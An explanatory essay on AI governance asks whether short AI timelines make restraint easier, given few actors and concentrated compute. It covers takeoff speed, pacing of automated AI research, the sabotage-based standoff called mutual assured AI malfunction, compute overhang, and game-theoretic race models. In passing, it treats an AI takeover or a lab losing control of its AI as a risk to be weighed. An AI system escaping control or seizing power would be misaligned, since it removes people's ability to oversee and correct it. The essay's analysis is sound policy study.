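# Whether short AI timelines make restraint easier by keeping actors and compute concentrated

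## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

"Short AI timelines" are forecasts that AI able to do nearly all intellectual work will exist within a few years. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether such an early arrival would make restraint easier, where restraint means deliberately not taking a step in AI development that one could take. One view is that it would, because training the most capable AI currently takes very large data centers and a great deal of money. Few organisations can do it, and satellites can photograph the buildings. If AI that can do nearly all intellectual work arrives soon, a handful of parties could agree on restraint among themselves, and none of them could easily hide a breach. By the 2040s, cheaper chips and better-known methods may have made it possible for many more actors to build AI that capable.

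The opposing view is that short timelines make restraint harder. Governments usually need years to negotiate an arms agreement and more years to build ways to verify it. A state that expects the race to end in two years also has a strong reason to try to win it.

Both views can be correct, since AI development can involve few actors and visible hardware and still leave those actors no time to negotiate. The dispute is then about which effect is larger, and whether something quicker than a treaty could restrain development while diplomats work. For example, rivals could watch each other's data centers through their own intelligence services and threaten to sabotage what they find.

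### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline here means the time from now until there is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A takeoff can be slow or fast whatever the timeline.

Short timelines and self-reinforcing takeoffs are easy to confuse because the same evidence often bears on both. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up research at one leading company. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took it as strong evidence for a shorter timeline but only moderate evidence for a self-reinforcing takeoff. In such a takeoff, more capable AI supplies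 more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if this whole loop is strong enough. Davidson's main doubt is about the step from labour to total effort, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and a shortage of chips may leave extra labour idle. AI could therefore take over all AI research quite soon and progress might still be only two or three times faster, though he thinks society could not handle that pace either.

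| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Few actors and visible equipment. Little time before human-level AI, but perhaps years after it in which to negotiate. | Few actors and visible equipment. Little time before human-level AI and almost none after it. |
| **Long timeline** | Probably more actors. Time to build trust and inspections both before and after human-level AI. | Probably more actors. Long preparation, then a sudden test of whatever the parties have built. |

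The four cells are not equally likely. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research group Forethought published as a rough note, compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, while by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The note also gives two reasons to expect slower takeoffs on longer timelines. First, AI can improve through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and AI will probably automate the fastest of these feedback loops, software, earliest. Second, if each gain in intelligence is hard to achieve, human-level AI arrives later and superintelligence follows it more slowly.

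The world with the fewest actors also tends to have the fastest takeoff. This is a problem for the hopeful view, because the conditions that make an agreement simple to draft tend to come with little time to draft it.

### Who would hold back, and from what

A frontier actor is a company or state able to train AI at or near the best current level. It needs compute above all, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it performs. Some capable models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters and run them. Once a company has released such a model, no later agreement among frontier actors can recall it.

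Restraint can be a single company's decision or part of an agreement, and it can fall well short of a halt. Much of the 2026 discussion is about pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. The main target of pacing is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, with little or no human work. Some writers call this recursion or recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

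The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined that request, found the word vague, and proposed a more exact meaning. Experts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff from that activity to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. IFP says that AI paced this way might still improve much faster than it does today. Pacing would restrict companies less than a pause, but it is harder to check, because monitors would need to know what kind of research the machines are doing and not just whether a data center is training new models.

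Restraint of either kind can also leave a compute overhang, which is unused capacity to scale AI up quickly. A company that stops training larger models but keeps installing chips can suddenly jump to much larger models when the restraint ends.

Verification means agreed procedures by which each side checks that the other is keeping a deal, such as inspections, declarations and monitoring devices. National technical means are the methods a state uses to monitor a rival without its permission, such as satellites, signals interception and other intelligence gathering. The phrase comes from the American and Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s. IFP recommends that government and industry develop verification technology together, and separately that intelligence agencies develop unilateral ways of monitoring compute. A state can start unilateral monitoring immediately, while verification requires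 the rival's agreement but can allow checks inside the rival's buildings.

### Three outcomes that people run together

Discussions of "coordination" on AI often conflate a standoff, an agreement without verification and a verified agreement, which need very different amounts of time.

In a standoff, each rival holds back because the other could sabotage its AI projects, not because either has promised to. Each side must be able to see what the other is doing and damage it, and they need some shared idea of the red lines, which are the acts that a state says or implies would provoke its response. A standoff can form without any meeting between the rivals. It can end, also without a meeting, if a government comes to believe that it can hide its project, defend it, or finish before the rival reacts.

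An agreement without verification puts the limits in writing. Two leaders could in principle announce one at a summit. Unlike in a standoff, the two sides share a definition of a breach, but each still has only its own intelligence gathering to detect one. The usual cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned a whole class of weapons without providing for routine inspections. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining.

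A verified agreement adds procedures for checking compliance. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles let each country post inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. For AI, someone would first have to design and test equivalent procedures, and each side would have to let its main competitor near its most valuable machines.

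Having few actors and conspicuous data centers clearly helps with a standoff, because it makes rivals easier to watch. It also helps with signing an unverified deal. It is much less clear how much it shortens the work of building verification, and evidence that a standoff could form quickly is not evidence that a verified agreement could be reached quickly.

The best-known account of such a standoff is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, proposed by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts with a state watching a rival make a bid for AI dominance. The rival may gain a decisive military advantage if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The watching state therefore has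 a reason to stop the project in either case, and its options range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centers. Since each power knows this about the others, none should attempt such a bid, much as the prospect of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike. The three believe AI superpowers are already in this position. They add that keeping it stable could require clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centers built far from cities and some transparency about what happens inside them, among other measures. Critics dispute whether the standoff would be stable.

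### How short timelines look at the end of 2026

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in expert human time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

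That doubling time amounts to a tenfold increase in a year, which would raise 27 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work by late 2027. The seven-month doubling time that IFP was still using in the summer would raise it to only a little over two weeks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This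 makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it affects the recent part of the curve less, because longer tasks there do get steadily harder.

A more serious limit is the kind of task, because software either runs or fails, while AI research also takes judgment about which experiments are worth doing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

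Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that OpenAI hopes to have a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic projecting full automation of AI research by 2028. These are targets set by firms with products and shares to sell. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that is slower, with more than 99% of AI research tasks automated by 2032.

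Some outside forecasters now expect faster progress than the companies do, largely because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this doubling implies a much larger increase in research labour. Capability grows through more compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold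 increase in labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised their forecasts because of this study. All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it describes the world without restraint. Less than three months earlier, the current speed-up had a chance of under 4% under their most aggressive model, which is a reason both to take the news seriously and to distrust the model.

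The study has a weakness that outsiders cannot fix. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the main published measure is the company's internal version of a public index. IFP noted that, as late as August, independent testing by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, on tasks from the group's daily work. None met the group's standard for an employee.

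Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is the most skeptical of the forecasts. He compares extrapolations of METR's curve with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current pace it would delay the forecasts by only a year and a half. Naam's evidence on growth is a stronger reason to doubt short timelines. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, full automation of AI research could slip into the 2030s, but four months of data from one company are too few to show that it will.

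## The case that early restraint is easier, and whether it justifies hurrying

People were asking how timelines affect restraint long before forecasts became this short. In 2019 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, asked whether coordination against building artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets easier or harder with time. AGI is an older and looser name for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. The question was about a demanding form of coordination, in which several teams could build AGI but all chose to wait until they were confident that people knew how to make it safe.

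Restraint may get harder over time for two reasons. First, computing gets cheaper, so more groups can afford an AGI project and more groups have to agree. But if only the method was missing, and the finished system would run on $10,000 of rented computing, the price of chips was not keeping anyone out. Second, more groups were entering the field. The questioner was fairly confident that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would build AGI if anyone did within a year, but expected a much more open contest in fifteen years.

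There were more reasons to think restraint would become easier with time. Over fifteen years, warnings about AI had gone from fringe to respectable, though still contested. If that trend continued, every developer might come to believe that it would lose by racing, though a bust in the AI industry could reverse the trend by making the warnings look silly. Laboratories might also learn to protect their secrets, so that if a team held back, a thief or departing employee could not take its work and complete it elsewhere. Monitoring might become more effective too, unless ways of evading it improved faster.

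Chips get cheaper and companies multiply whether or not anyone wants an agreement, while security, monitoring and a shared sense of danger improve mainly when people work on them. A longer timeline therefore helps restraint only if people use the extra years for that work, and a shorter one does less harm if that work has already begun.

A survey of governance strategies from late 2022 drew practical advice from the same considerations. It compared a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it comes later. For the early world, it gave an 85% probability that AGI would be built by one of fewer than 15 organisations already trying to build it, and a 60% probability that the supply of compute would still be centralised. The later world it described had governments in the race, a stronger China and quite possibly more than 50 companies. The hopeful view relies on this contrast,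 yet for short timelines the survey advised caution about large-scale coordination, because coalitions take years to assemble, and recommended working on the safety culture of the few leading companies instead. Hardly any government was paying attention at the time, and the small number of actors seemed a reason to work with companies one by one.

The hopeful view became part of OpenAI's stated strategy in February 2023, when its chief executive wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people there thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff (Altman, 2023). He argued that shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination" and leave less of a compute overhang, which makes a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff, in turn, gives people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. In a note he considered it lucky that AGI seems to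 need huge amounts of compute, because the world will then know who is working on it. He also thought that AGI projects would probably have to slow down together at critical moments.

Altman did not explain why coordination would be easier. Later that year, two writers outside the company tried to fill in the argument in a form he might recognise, though neither fully accepted it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) starts from the fact that there were only a handful of frontier laboratories at the time, all of them Western. More could appear as profits grew, laggards caught up, or staff left to found rivals. Most of the existing laboratories acknowledged the risk and supported safety work, but later ones might be less careful. Training also took so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it, which might not stay true. Under these conditions,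 the leading developers could slow down together once a test showed that a system was dangerous.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these sources give an argument with five steps.

| Premise | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. If AI that can do nearly all intellectual work comes soon, only a few companies or states will be able to build it. | Whether fewer actors make agreement easier |
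| 2. Building it will take large stocks of chips, in few hands and easy to see. | How concentrated computing power is, and how fast that fades |
| 3. All the parties will feel the danger. | Whether a visible shared danger produces quick agreement |
| 4. Few parties, visible equipment and a common fear make restraint easier to agree on. | Whether fewer actors make agreement easier; Whether a visible shared danger produces quick agreement |
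| 5. This advantage outweighs the time that a short timeline takes away. | What a short horizon does to trust and to the incentive to keep a deal; How long it takes to build verification; and the two sections after it, on standoffs |

Premise 3 conflicts somewhat with the others. In the 2019 discussion, growing acceptance of the danger was a reason to expect coordination to get easier with time. A short timeline gives the fear less time to spread, unless AI becomes frightening quickly enough to make up for it. Altman said only that he hoped the size of the stakes would unite people. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* lists as an open question whether an alarming test result would be enough to make the parties agree.

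### From a forecast to a policy

If all five premises are true, they support the forecast that restraint will be easier to arrange if AI arrives soon than if it arrives late. Altman's company could also treat them as a reason to make AI arrive sooner. That policy needs more support than the forecast does, because speeding AI up also changes the conditions that were supposed to make agreement easy.

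A commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* granted that short timelines can be good for coordination, but thought the launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 had shortened them while making the race much worse. A product that brings AGI closer by attracting rivals and investors works against premise 1. If AGI comes early because it needs less compute than people expected, more actors can afford it and their data centers are harder to pick out. The forecast holds best if AGI comes early even though it is expensive, and hurrying can't create those conditions.

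The case for hurrying also depends on speed making a slow takeoff more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* concedes that a long timeline with a slow takeoff looks better in the abstract, since it offers as much time during takeoff and more before it. One commenter objected that takeoff speed is mostly a fact about the technology, so companies that bring AGI forward cannot simply choose how fast takeoff will be.

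Another reader defended hurrying with invented numbers. In one world, takeoff is fast and safety is very hard, and hurrying cuts the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and safety is only tricky, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying raises the overall chance of survival from 3% to 25%. It would still improve the overall chance if the second world's probability were anything more than about 2%, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed jump from 5% to 50%. The compute overhang is the main mechanism that might produce such a jump.

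### When delay creates an overhang

Suppose the largest training run uses 100,000 chips, and developers agree to train nothing larger for three years. Chip factories keep working, and the number of chips a developer can gather triples each year. When the agreement ends, the next run can use 2.7 million chips, a 27-fold increase in one step. Without the agreement, training runs would have grown in three steps, tripling each time, and people would have had about a year to study the AI produced at each step.

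Better methods can pile up unused in the same way. Alexander (2023), a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, reconstructs the argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* to criticise it. On this argument, if researchers find the easy improvements now, an AI somewhat cleverer than people will need many more chips to become vastly cleverer. Chips are slow to gather and hard to hide, and a developer that has just spent $100 million on computers will take a while to raise $1 billion for the next set. If researchers leave the easy improvements undiscovered, that AI may find them itself and become vastly cleverer on the hardware it already has.

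Both mechanisms are plausible, but they do not show that short timelines leave less overhang. If AGI arrived before developers had scaled up as far as their money allows, they could scale a great deal further as soon as it worked, so this very short timeline would come with a very large overhang. This puzzled people who discussed Altman's statement in 2023, and some concluded that he must instead have been comparing building AGI now with stopping work for ten years while hardware improves.

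That comparison is fair, but it is about stopping. Ten years of steady work and ten idle years followed by a rush are both ten-year timelines, but unused capacity builds up only during the idle years. The overhang argument is therefore a good objection to a pause on training that leaves chip production and research alone. It gives no reason to go faster than the ordinary pace, and it doesn't rule out restraint that also covers chips. Altman himself suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* treats it as an open question whether anyone can slow AI without building up an overhang, and one reader of it thought chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software because they depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

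A badly designed pause could still do harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, including the overhang and an extreme version of it in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it. He also warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless, so that people refuse to pause again when it would help.

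### What a month is worth

Hurrying gives up time before takeoff in the hope of getting some back during it. Suppose that at the present pace, AI will be able to do all AI research in 36 months, and takeoff will then last 12 months. Now suppose the leading companies hurry and cut the 36 months to 30. Because they have already used up the spare chips and the easy ideas, takeoff lasts 15 months. Superintelligence arrives after 45 months instead of 48, but people have 15 months instead of 12 to study very capable systems.

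The rate of six months for three comes from a reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff*, who guessed that better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to progress. If so, a six-month pause in AI work loses about three months later on, because chips keep improving during the pause while algorithms don't. By the same reasoning, hurrying by six months now gains about three months later.

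Let *w* be the number of months before takeoff that one month during takeoff is worth. In the example, hurrying gives up 6 months before takeoff and gains the equivalent of 3*w*, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is greater than 2. More generally, if hurrying gives up *L* months now and has a probability *p* of gaining *G* months during takeoff, it is worthwhile when *w* > *L*/(*pG*).

| Months lost now | Months regained in takeoff | Chance of regaining them | Hurrying pays if a takeoff month is worth more than |
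|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | certain | 2 ordinary months |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | certain | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 50% | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | – | hurrying never pays |

There are decent reasons to think *w* is above 1. Safety researchers can experiment on the systems that worry them, legislators tend to react to products that already exist, and people learn to live with AI by using it. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* put the value for safety research at 10. At that value, hurrying would be well worth it in the first two rows and a slight net loss in the fourth.

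The value is unlikely to be the same for every task, and for restraint it could be much lower. Engineers have to design, test and install monitoring equipment, and diplomats have to agree on who may inspect what. Better AI may help with the design, but much of the rest will take just as long whenever it is done. If a month is worth the same in either period, hurrying leaves three months less for the whole job. A high value makes sense if the obstacle is political will, because governments that won't negotiate until something frightens them will make little progress before then and need every month afterwards. Whether hurrying helps restraint therefore depends on whether political will or time is scarcer.

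Bostrom gives the most careful account of why extra time might be so valuable late in AI development. He divides the future into a phase before AGI is ready and a phase in which its developers have it but hold back from deploying it widely. In the first phase, safety work advances at a moderate pace because nobody has AGI to work with. Once AGI exists, safety work advances very rapidly for some weeks or months and stays fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its old pace for several years and finally becomes very slow. On this account, a month of holding back is worth more than a month today only during about the first year. Bostrom summarizes the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take their time before deploying it widely.

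Much of the urgency in Bostrom's paper is unrelated to coordination. He counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die each day, and he expects superintelligence to cure ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. A reader who also cares about future generations, or who doubts the 1,400 years, will not get this result.

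Even so, his next model often recommends waiting. If safety work removes a constant share of the risk each year, the best delay is

*t\** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI. For a risk of 20% that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a little over three years. For a starting risk of 50% it gives about seven. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase as well, many of his scenarios do favour speeding it up.

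This is hard to use as an argument for hurrying because Bostrom's decision-maker can pause for as long as seems best, while real developers have rivals. Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months, which leaves a company little room to pause alone. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle. Hurrying makes sense only for a developer who can count on being able to pause later, and the five premises concern whether any developer can. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

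Alexander set three conditions for giving up time now to gain time later: the trade must actually gain time, a little later time must be worth a lot of present time, and everyone involved must do their part at the end. In 2023 he doubted all three. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI taking the lead, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. The safety researchers he talked to were already fully occupied with existing AI, and one told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

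Third, he doubted that companies which had raced for years would become careful at the last moment, or that governments would respond well to a crisis. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability, and they proposed limits again in November 2026, but these are only proposals. The first doubt still looks sound, because Bostrom thinks the leads are still short. The second is weaker than it was, because the systems available for study in 2026 are far closer to the ones that worry people. That also makes a month of restraint now more valuable, which reduces the advantage of waiting.

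### Buying more chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with what he had written a year before. If takeoff would be slow because chips are scarce, a huge increase in supply would remove that limit. Even 1% of the sum would have nearly doubled a year's worldwide spending on chip-making equipment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the article's comments, argued that nobody can both multiply investment in hardware and cite the danger of an overhang as a reason to press on.

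A defender could reply that chips in use are not an overhang, because progress stays steady if developers train a bigger model each time a new batch arrives. That answers the worry about a sudden jump after a pause, but it does little to address what happens when AI begins to improve its own software. The speed of takeoff then depends partly on how many chips there are to run AI researchers and test their ideas. Chips that had been serving customers can be switched to this work, so a larger stock allows a faster takeoff even if none of it was ever idle.

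OpenAI has kept building, and in June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a chip it designed to run trained models. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) describes the company as getting ahead on compute. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) presents OpenAI's data centers, chips, models and products as one system whose parts strengthen each other. She reports that on a public benchmark Jalapeño processed more per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with. OpenAI has ordinary business reasons for all of this, but a company that expected scarce compute to give the world a slow takeoff would do the opposite.

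The 2024 plan is also relevant to premise 2. One commenter on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions* understood it as a plan to build many more chip factories around the world, and noted that this would make specialised chips harder to control. A company that hurries in this way may get AGI sooner, but compute may be less concentrated by then.

### Whether an earlier world is a better one

For each of the three dates it compares, Forethought's note also estimates how good the future is likely to be if people avoid a takeover by AI itself. Two Forethought researchers each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them together.

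| First estimate / second estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group ends up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| No major failure to reflect on values or to bargain over them | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
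| Value of the future, where 1 is close to the best possible | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both researchers rate 2035 highest, by 29% and 54% over 2027. They rate 2027 lower mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize control, and 2045 lower mainly because China is more likely to lead, which both think makes extreme concentration of power more likely. (The first researcher's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, so the printed 0.14 seems to be a slip, but the ranking is the same either way.) The note describes these ratings as guesses and says the two might have put the short timeline first had they done the exercise on another day.

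The table leaves out the risk of an AI takeover, which is higher on short timelines according to the note. Including it strengthens the case against hurrying from 2035 to 2027, since 2035 is then better on both the table's figures and takeover risk. The comparison between 2027 and 2045 becomes close. With the first researcher's corrected figures, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% in the 2027 world, it would have to be about 94% in the 2045 world for the two to be equally good. The second researcher's figures for the two dates are almost equal before takeover risk is included, so any real reduction in that risk would favour 2045.

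The note's description of the 2027 world, which has the fewest actors and the most concentrated compute, includes no binding international agreement on such AI. Its writers evidently did not expect those conditions to produce a treaty in time. The note also predicts slower takeoffs on longer timelines, while Altman and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* say the opposite.

Forethought and Altman can both be right. Forethought's argument is largely about what we could infer from a late arrival about how hard AGI is to build, while Altman's is about the effect of a delay, which would let chips accumulate. Takeoff may be gentle if AGI arrives late because it is hard to build, but violent if it arrives late because developers stopped training while factories kept making chips. Hurrying would prevent the second case, but so would an agreement that limits chips as well as training.

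## Whether fewer actors make agreement easier

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation of why small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. When everyone in a group benefits from something whether or not they contribute to it, each member is tempted to free-ride, leaving others to provide it. In a small group, one member may gain enough to contribute even if nobody else does, and members soon notice when someone stops contributing.

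Restraint in AI has a similar structure. Suppose a developer loses 10 units of value by holding back, and gains 30 if every developer holds back, because that removes a shared danger. If all developers add equally to the danger, one of two can remove half of it alone, which is worth 15 units to it, more than it loses. One of five can remove only a fifth, which is worth 6 units, so it has reason to hold back only if others do the same.

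*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives three reasons why cooperation between states gets harder as their number grows. One is that finding terms to suit everyone takes more information and more bargaining. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, each of two governments had to work out what the other would accept, and they managed it. In 1914, the governments of Europe had to identify who mattered and what each of them wanted, which was far harder.

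A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, cannot tell whether others are cheating, or is too weak at home to respond. Punishing a violator without hurting other members is harder too. If one of two developers breaks a deal, the other can resume training and hurt only the violator. But if one of ten breaks it and another resumes training in response, the eight that kept their word also suffer, and the deal may collapse.

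With *n* parties, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs have to watch each other. If each party independently has a 5% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Parties | Pairs | Chance that at least one is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 23% |
| 15 | 105 | 54% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 92% |

The last two rows roughly match the early and late worlds in the 2022 survey of governance strategies, so they show what could be lost if timelines are long.

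Institutions can offset some of the difficulty of having many parties. Fifty parties that accept one inspectorate need 50 inspection arrangements, instead of the 1,225 needed if every pair makes its own. Oye describes how Japan and the NATO countries kept a common list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union, so all of them knew what counted as a breach. But he notes that states usually have to cooperate before they can create such institutions. Having few parties therefore helps most when there is no time to build institutions, as would be the case on a short timeline. With more time, even a large group can in theory sustain cooperation if its members expect to keep dealing with each other.

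### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with nobody restraining them. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

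A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own cuts are less likely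 to cause a disaster.

If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead, *Δ*, over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to run at a safety level *Δ* below the leader's. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety level exceeds *Δ*/*e*, so the leader settles there. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. In a third version of the model, each team knows only its own capability, and stronger teams take more care than weaker ones.

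The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

At either level of enmity, five teams are more dangerous than two. In other cases, more teams can lower the risk. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

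Enmity between teams matters about as much as the number of teams. When all capabilities are public, two bitter rivals are slightly more dangerous than four teams that dislike each other half as much.

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that information raises the risk. Two bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability take every precaution, but they cause a disaster 42% of the time if they know exactly how their capabilities compare. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public knowledge, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and *µ* are low.

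Today's frontier is closest to the model's public case, since companies release their AI systems and outsiders rank them within days. In the model, the dangerous information is how capable a rival is, whereas an inspector would mainly check whether a rival is keeping its word. Teams in the model cannot make promises, so it does not cover that second kind of information, and its results are not evidence against monitoring. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capability can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

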